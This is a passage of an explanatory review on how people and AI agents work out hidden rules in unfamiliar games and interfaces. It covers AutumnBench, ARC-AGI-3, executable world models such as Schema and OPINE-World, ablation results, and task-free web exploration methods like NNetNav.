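| Model | Year of score | Overall | Prediction | Change detection | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
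| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 2025 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 19.9% | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |

Guessing would score about 17% on prediction. An agent that acted at random reached about 40% of the planning targets within a thousand steps, and only Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher planning score. A program with access to the true rules of every world still did worse than people on all three types of test, partly because it had to cope with chance and searched only ten moves ahead when planning. A low score can therefore reflect poor use of a good model.

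### Resetting and waiting

People reset and waited more often than the models did. In the researchers' tally of distinct actions, resets and waits each made up about 12.5% of what people did, while no model in the original tests exceeded 7% for the two combined. People reset at least once in every one of the 43 worlds, but Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of them.

One of Claude 4 Sonnet's attempts shows why waiting matters. In a world with a blue square, the model pressed the right arrow, saw the square move left, and concluded that the controls were reversed. It then saw the square move left when it pressed up or down too, and go back and forth at the edge when it pressed any of the four keys. It never tried the wait action while exploring. In the test recording, the square moved while nobody was pressing anything, so it had probably been moving by itself all along.

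The model wrongly represented an exogenous feature as controllable. A few wait actions would have revealed the error. An agent exploring the box could make the same mistake if it happened to press A each time the light changed. It could find the mistake by doing nothing for a while and checking whether the light still changed.

Warrier and colleagues suggest that people use resets as experiments. They measured how similar a player's actions were before and after each reset, on a scale from 0 to 1. People averaged 0.64, and the models averaged between 0.19 and 0.36. People's higher score is consistent with repeating a sequence of actions with one change to see its effect.

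The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The human version of the game ran at three to eight frames a second and recorded a wait whenever a person did nothing, while a model had to choose to wait. Since waits counted as actions in the comparison, long pauses before and after a reset would make the two sequences look alike. Of the original five models, o3 had the lowest similarity but the highest score. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to manipulate how players explore to establish a causal link.

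Triggering fewer rules explains only part of the gap. While exploring, people triggered 92.5% of the rules that governed these worlds, and the original models triggered between 69% and 83%. Most of the models scored higher in worlds where they had triggered more rules, but Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the rules and scored only 25.6%. Missing a single rule can ruin an answer, so a model's score can be well below the percentage of rules it triggered. The models also handled their evidence badly, often using a rule they had inferred even after identifying that the test contradicted it.

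### How much better were people?

The human score overstates how well a typical participant did. The score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, chosen because people recruited online vary a lot in how hard they try. Suppose a problem is pass or fail, and each person has a 30% chance of passing. The 80th percentile counts as a pass if at least five of the 20 people pass, which happens about 76% of the time. A group of people who each solve 30% of the problems could therefore get a human score of about 76%, while a model with the same ability would average 30% because it had only one attempt per problem.

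Excluding people who weren't trying is reasonable, but the method also rewards luck and gives people the benefit of 20 attempts. The real gap was probably large, but smaller than the one between 90.2% and 39.9%.

Knowing the type of test in advance also gave people and models a hint about which details would matter. Each person took only one type of test.

The scores are also old for AI systems. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models on ARC-AGI-3, far below GPT-6.2 Astra's later results, so newer models would probably do much better on AutumnBench too. (*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) also compares how people and AI agents learn unfamiliar games.)

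### What people already know

People started AutumnBench already knowing a good deal that the models had to work out. They saw a moving picture, in which a group of cells that moves together looks like one object, while the models got lists of colour names. To measure how much this kind of knowledge helps, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) changed the appearance of a simple video game but kept its rules the same. When they hid the visual clues people normally rely on, people took more than twenty minutes to finish instead of about two. Knowing that things are objects helped more than knowing what particular objects were for.

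That game had a goal, but the knowledge would help just as much without one. It makes some abstractions much easier to think of than others. A person probably wouldn't track only whether the box's latch and indicator agree, because the two look like separate things. So people start with far fewer than 4,140 groupings to choose from. But the lamp, the latch and the light are all equally good objects, so a person can't use this knowledge to decide which of them to leave out.

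People also invent goals. Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz (2023) found that four- and five-year-olds went to unnecessary trouble to fetch or find things during play, though the same children were efficient when they had a practical reason to be. Du and colleagues found preliminary evidence that children explored Crafter better when they talked to themselves about their goals. An invented goal works like a temporary reward. Like the people in Ho's mazes, someone who decides to make the box's lamp flash can ignore anything irrelevant to that goal, such as the indicator. If they get bored and try to make the lamp match the indicator instead, they will have to pay attention to the indicator again. Their final model will probably contain whatever their goals required, so the kinds of goals people tend to invent act as a reward prior.

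Guesses about purpose restrict the model in another way. The students assumed that the designers had given each part of BigTrak a function, and the taught children assumed that the adult had shown them everything worth knowing. Such assumptions are useful because they are often right, but here they led the students to puzzle over decoration and the children to miss some functions.

Such guesses may explain why a person who explores a device would include the lights in a model but leave out the hum of the fan. A person expects that somebody added the lights, but not the hum, to tell them something. If pressing buttons affects neither, an agent that models only what it can control would drop both. If the hum is easier to predict, an agent that is penalized for using memory and rewarded only for prediction might include the hum first. None of these experiments directly tested whether such guesses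 explain what people leave out, because participants without a task were never asked which details they had left out.

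## How do current AI agents work out an interface without instructions?

Shrager's students tried to understand a toy tank using ideas they already had, such as stored programs and clock faces. Agents built on large language models now approach unfamiliar games in a similar way, but many also write their theory of the game as a program, called an *executable world model*. They can run this program on past experience to see exactly where the theory is wrong.

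### A theory that runs

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes such a system. It uses a coding agent, which is a language model that can write files and run programs. The procedure has six steps, and most similar systems use some version of it:

1. *Guess the objects.* The agent turns the picture into a list of things and their properties, such as "latch: open".
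2. *Write the rules.* It writes a program that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state.
3. *Replay the past.* It runs the program on every recorded action and compares the predictions with what happened.
4. *Simplify.* It replaces special cases with shared rules, then replays the past again.
5. *Plan.* It searches inside the program for actions that lead to a goal. This uses up no moves in the real game.
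6. *Act.* It carries out the plan one action at a time, stops at the first wrong prediction, and revises the program.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, write the program as a function $P$:

$$(\hat o_{t+1},\,z_{t+1})=P(z_t,\,o_t,\,a_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent sees at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action, $\hat o_{t+1}$ is the predicted next observation, and $z_t$ is anything the program has to store. The commands in BigTrak's memory would go in $z_t$, because the toy doesn't display them.

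Suppose the box starts with its latch open and its lamp off. The agent presses A twice, and the lamp goes on, then off. It then presses B, and the latch shuts. The agent writes two rules, "A switches the lamp" and "B switches the latch", which correctly predict all three results.

The agent now plans to light the lamp. According to its program, one press of A is enough, but the lamp stays dark. Two changes to the program would each fit all four results. Either A works only while the latch is open, or A works only for the first two presses. The first change is simpler, because the second needs a counter that the agent has no other use for. To check, the agent looks for an experiment where the two changed programs predict different results, and presses B and then A. The lamp lights, which rules out the counter.

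The indicator light changes colour at the next step. The agent could add the rule "the light changes at step seven", which would pass the replay but wouldn't predict any later change. If the simplification step removes this rule, the replay fails again. The procedure can't resolve this because it requires a program that predicts every next picture with certainty, and the light changes by chance.

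### Games that hide their rules

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, so agents don't have to account for chance when they work out what an action does. The player can use up to five keys, undo the last move, or click on a cell, and nothing moves between turns. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

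*ARC-AGI-3* is designed to limit how much a player's earlier knowledge helps. Its games draw on only a few basic ideas, such as that objects persist, shapes have symmetries, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers also checked that the games were different enough from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

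The score compares how many actions an agent and a person need to complete each level. Thinking and running code don't count as actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tested the games, and the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. An agent that completes every level in no more actions than the baseline scores 100%.

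A typical person doesn't score 100%, because people who fail a level aren't counted in its median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The games do provide a reward signal, because players can tell when they have completed a level. Most players therefore get an early example of what counts as winning from the opening level. AutumnBench gives no such signal during exploration, so it is closer to learning without a reward.

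### What the agent tries next

Rodionov's agent tries to complete the level and learns from plans that fail. It has no curiosity formula. Between attempts, a fixed script prompts it to simplify its program. With GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%.

Schema leaves more to the language model. The model chooses a target, and the system searches inside the program for a way to reach it. The target can be a win, a point on the way to one, or a situation that would test an uncertain rule. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Anthropic's ordinary coding tool. Across all 183 levels, Schema used 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

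Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, add a measure of whether the agent's description of the world leaves something out. Their system counts what happens to each type of object after each action in each visible context. In a deterministic world, the same action in the same circumstances always has the same effect, so mixed effects suggest that the agent is treating different circumstances as the same. For one combination $j$ of object type, action and context, let $n_j$ be the number of observations, $C_j(e)$ the number with effect $e$, and $m$ the number of possible effects. With the simplest settings, the system calculates

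$$\hat q_j(e)=\frac{1+C_j(e)}{m+n_j},\qquad \eta_j=\frac{H(\hat q_j)}{\log m},$$

where $H$ is entropy. The result $\eta_j$ is near 0 if the effect is almost certain and 1 if all effects seem equally likely. The average of $\eta_j$ over all combinations, weighted by $n_j$, is what the system's logs label *ontology error*.

Suppose an agent has pressed the box's button A ten times, five of them with the latch open, but tracks only the lamp. The lamp changed five times and stayed the same five times, so $\eta_j$ is 1. If the agent groups the presses by whether the latch was open, each group has only one effect, and $\eta_j$ falls to 0.59. After a hundred presses, it would fall to 0.14. It stays above zero because the formula allows for effects the agent hasn't seen yet. The system tests such splits and keeps those that reduce the uncertainty enough. This resembles Dean and Givan's splitting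 procedure, but it starts from recorded effects instead of rewards.

The system also shows the agent which combinations have mixed effects or too few tests. With this guidance, the agent using Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% and completed 160 levels, compared with 58.2% and 126 levels without it. Choosing objects at random was a poor substitute for this guidance. The unguided agent often repeated familiar sequences without trying the interaction it needed.

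On the box, however, this measure would direct the agent to the indicator light. No split can explain why the light changes on a tenth of the steps. The system prioritizes combinations with the largest $n_j\eta_j$, which grows by about 0.47 bits per step for the light. The light would eventually reach the top of the list and stay there, which is a version of the noisy television problem. Courtis and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic games. They also found that exploration sometimes targeted uncertainties irrelevant to the goal, though the agent often couldn't have known in advance that they were irrelevant.

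Two other systems explore without a hidden goal. In WorldLLM, which Guillaume Levy and colleagues introduced in 2025, one language model uses a theory written in plain English to predict what will happen. A second language model proposes better theories, and an exploring agent earns a reward for finding events that are improbable under the current theory. The method improved predictions in a text game about combining objects. But rewarding improbable events is a way of rewarding prediction error, so the agent could also get stuck on noise.

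*One Life to Learn* describes OneLife, a system that turns the record of play into many small laws, each with a condition and an effect, and learns how much weight to give each one. The laws predict probabilities, so they can describe chance events, such as a light that changes one time in ten. OneLife did better than the researchers' comparison method in 16 of 23 test scenarios.

| System | What steers exploration | What favours a simple model |
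| --- | --- | --- |
| Rodionov's agent | Attempts to complete the level, and failed predictions | Repeated prompts to merge special cases |
| Schema | Targets that the language model chooses | No separate step |
| OPINE-World | Attempts to complete the level, and mixed or rarely tested effects | A critic that looks for rules tied to one layout |
| WorldLLM | Events that the current theory makes improbable | Theories brief enough to put in a prompt |
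| OneLife | A prompt to experience as many mechanics as possible | Small separate laws, with less weight for those that predict badly |

### Does the agent need to write a program?

Rodionov's original agent combined a program, simplification and replay, so its score didn't show which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions:

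- *Text:* the agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- *Program:* it must also maintain an executable model and a planner, in whatever form it likes.
- *Simplification:* it also receives prompts to simplify its model and planner.
- *Verification:* it also receives templates and checking tools, and its program must reproduce the recorded pictures exactly.

All four versions could run code, so even the text version could write a quick script when needed. Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the scores, with the number of unsolved levels (out of 183) in brackets.

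| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% (85) | 33.5% (92) | 30.6% (88) | 39.2% (78) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% (71) | 44.7% (73) | 53.1% (59) | 53.7% (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% (36) | 51.2% (53) | 58.4% (34) | 65.6% (22) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% (17) | 69.7% (17) | 73.1% (14) | 74.8% (12) |

A stronger model or more reasoning raised the score of every version. Requiring a program raised the score in only one of the four settings and lowered it by almost eight points in another. Simplification then raised the score in three settings but lowered it for the weakest agent. Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting might harm an agent that didn't yet have a stable theory. The verification version scored highest in every setting, by 0.6 to 6.8 points, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens,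 weighted by price, as the text version.

The smaller differences may be due to chance. In one game, the verification version with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort completed only one of six levels and scored 4.8%, because later levels count for more. In the other three settings, the same version scored between 48% and 100% on that game. One unlucky game can lower the average by nearly four points, which is more than the gap between the best and second-best versions at either extra-high setting. The verification version added the templates, tools and exact replay together, so the study can't separate their effects. It also didn't test verification without simplification.

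Rodionov then gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, to slightly improved text and verification versions.

| Version and effort | Score | Unsolved levels | Total actions | Weighted tokens (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text, extra high | 92.3% | 5 | – | 32 |
| Verification, extra high | 99.0% | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Text, maximum | 96.0% | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Verification, maximum | 98.8% | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

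At maximum effort, the text version completed all the levels in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. A strong enough agent can therefore complete these games efficiently without the other three requirements, although verification still helped it use fewer actions.

Zeng and colleagues got a different result when they removed parts of Schema. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that had taken people the most actions.

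| Version of Schema | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past observations | 62.3% |
| No planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| Text instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Replacing Schema's program with text lowered the score by 14 points, a much larger drop than in most of Rodionov's comparisons. The games were harder, and removing the program also disrupts the rest of Schema, which needs a program to check and search. Rodionov's text agent used a system that worked without a program.

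The most damaging change in this test was letting the agent continue after a wrong prediction. In one game, the agent assumed it could reuse refuelling stations. It took 42 more actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to a spent station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions in this version came after a prediction had failed within the same plan. Rodionov's ablation didn't test the effect of stopping after a wrong prediction. The verification version had a tool that stopped at the first error, but the agent's instructions didn't mention it.

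Together, the two studies support checking predictions against experience more strongly than they support any particular way of writing down the theory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* is consistent with this conclusion, since all three systems it lists as reaching at least 99% on the public games in July 2026 test their rules against observations. One of them, Retrodict, requires a proposed rule to account for the recorded history before the agent acts on it.

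Schema also helped outside ARC-AGI-3. DiG-bench is a set of text games with hidden rules, where wrong answers can lose the player lives. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, Schema won 19 of the 21 public games and lost 34 lives, while a basic set-up won 11 games and lost 96 lives. At maximum effort, Schema won all 21.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best verified score for a leading model on games outside the public set was 0.51%. By July it had risen to 7.78%, according to Zeng and colleagues.

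Part of the difficulty came from the standard test software. OpenAI found that it discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. After OpenAI changed the software to keep the reasoning and summarise older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% with its provider's memory features. With those features it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, so it gained more from memory than from longer reasoning about each move. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it is usually about as efficient as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people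 even when they solved a game.

These games were not public, so Astra's score can't come from memorising them. Rodionov couldn't rule out memorisation for his results on the public games. The December results confirmed the pattern. Besides GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score, Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with Google's memory features and 49.8% without them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score under the standard set-up, at 81.2%.

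The standard set-up carries forward only the notes that the model saves, so the model has to choose which details to keep. Astra wrote these notes in a compact notation of its own. In one game, it used less than a line to record the turn number, its position, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing, whereas the full picture takes 16,384 bits to store. In another game, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of moving parts, and 3 and 2 for their lengths.

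The notes are a practical example of abstraction because they keep variables that affect what the next action will do and leave out most of the picture. But the 37-point gap between the two set-ups suggests that they often left out something useful, although some of the gap may arise because the memory features also save the model from working out its plans again.

An agent can avoid some of this difficulty by storing everything and looking up details when it needs them. The PRO-LONG system does this by keeping the complete history in a file that the model can search with code. Strands Agents, a project that makes software for building agents, reports that PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than Schema and a similar system, with comparable scores. The agent still has to decide which details matter, but it can revise that decision without repeating the experience.

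When ARC Prize gave Astra this system, Astra wrote executable models. In a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added programs for combat and patrol movements, and another that checked its predictions against what it saw.

### What narrows down the model?

Testing theories against past observations rules out false ones but does little to simplify a true one. The verification version of Rodionov's agent had to match all 4,096 cells of every recorded picture, apart from animations. Of the box's eight consistent abstractions, only the complete one could pass such a test. Rodionov recognised that exact matching might make the agent work on decorative details, but might also draw its attention to a clue it would otherwise miss. His tools let the agent override a detail it couldn't explain, but reported each override as a problem to fix.

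Courtis and colleagues let their agent ignore a timer that changes after every action, but only if the timer is a straight strip no more than two cells wide. They therefore decided in advance what kind of detail the agent could treat as meaningless.

Preferring short programs doesn't remove such details either, because it only favours the shorter of the programs that make the same predictions. It helps mainly in situations the agent hasn't seen, where "A works only while the latch is open" will usually be right more often than a rule with an arbitrary counter.

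Organising a program by object type too early can be harmful. Courtis and colleagues gave several versions of their system the same record of play and tested their predictions on new situations. The version that had to organise its program strictly by object type did worst. It sometimes sorted objects into the wrong types when it had little evidence, and its program then needed a lot of work to correct.

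Knowledge from the language model's training helps more in selecting variables, as people's knowledge of objects does, but it can also mislead the agent. Rodionov reports that ARC Prize studied 160 recorded games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found agents applying unsuitable ideas from games they already knew.

The expectation that a game has a goal has the most direct effect on which details the agent needs. Once the agent guesses the goal, it can choose which details to model as it would if it knew the reward. Its plan then either completes the level or exposes a mistake that matters for the goal. An agent without a goal can find mistakes just as easily, but it can't tell which are worth correcting.

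The games also make this easier than most devices would. Their designers wanted each game to combine several mechanics, so much of what a player discovers will be useful later. A high score is strong evidence that an agent can find hidden rules and goals, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a useless detail.

### Exploring software without a task

Websites and phone apps have no levels to complete, so an agent that explores them without a task gets no comparable signal. Shikhar Murty and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with a method called NNetNav. A language model explores a website, and at intervals the system prompts a language model to name a task that the actions so far would accomplish. If the model produces no sensible task, the system abandons the attempt. The successful attempts become training examples, with the generated tasks as their instructions.

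Murty and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,000 of these examples. Its success rate on WebArena, a set of realistic website tasks, rose from about 1% to 16%. The model is far weaker than current ones, but the improvement shows that exploration without human instructions can produce useful training data.

Other systems invent their tasks at a different point. OS-Genesis, which Qiushi Sun and colleagues published in 2024, first clicks on parts of an interface, compares the screen before and after each click, and then works out what larger task the click might belong to. GUI-explorer, from 2025, first guesses what an app is for from its screenshots and its internal list of screens, and then explores with goals based on that guess.

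None of these systems needs a person to set the tasks, but they all rely on a language model's predictions of what people want from software, which work as a reward prior. On the box, the model would accept "turn on the lamp" as a sensible task but would probably reject "make the latch agree with the indicator". The prior suits most software because people design buttons and menus for tasks that users can name. It suits an unlabelled warning light less well, because nobody would ask an agent to turn the light on, so the agent might ignore it.
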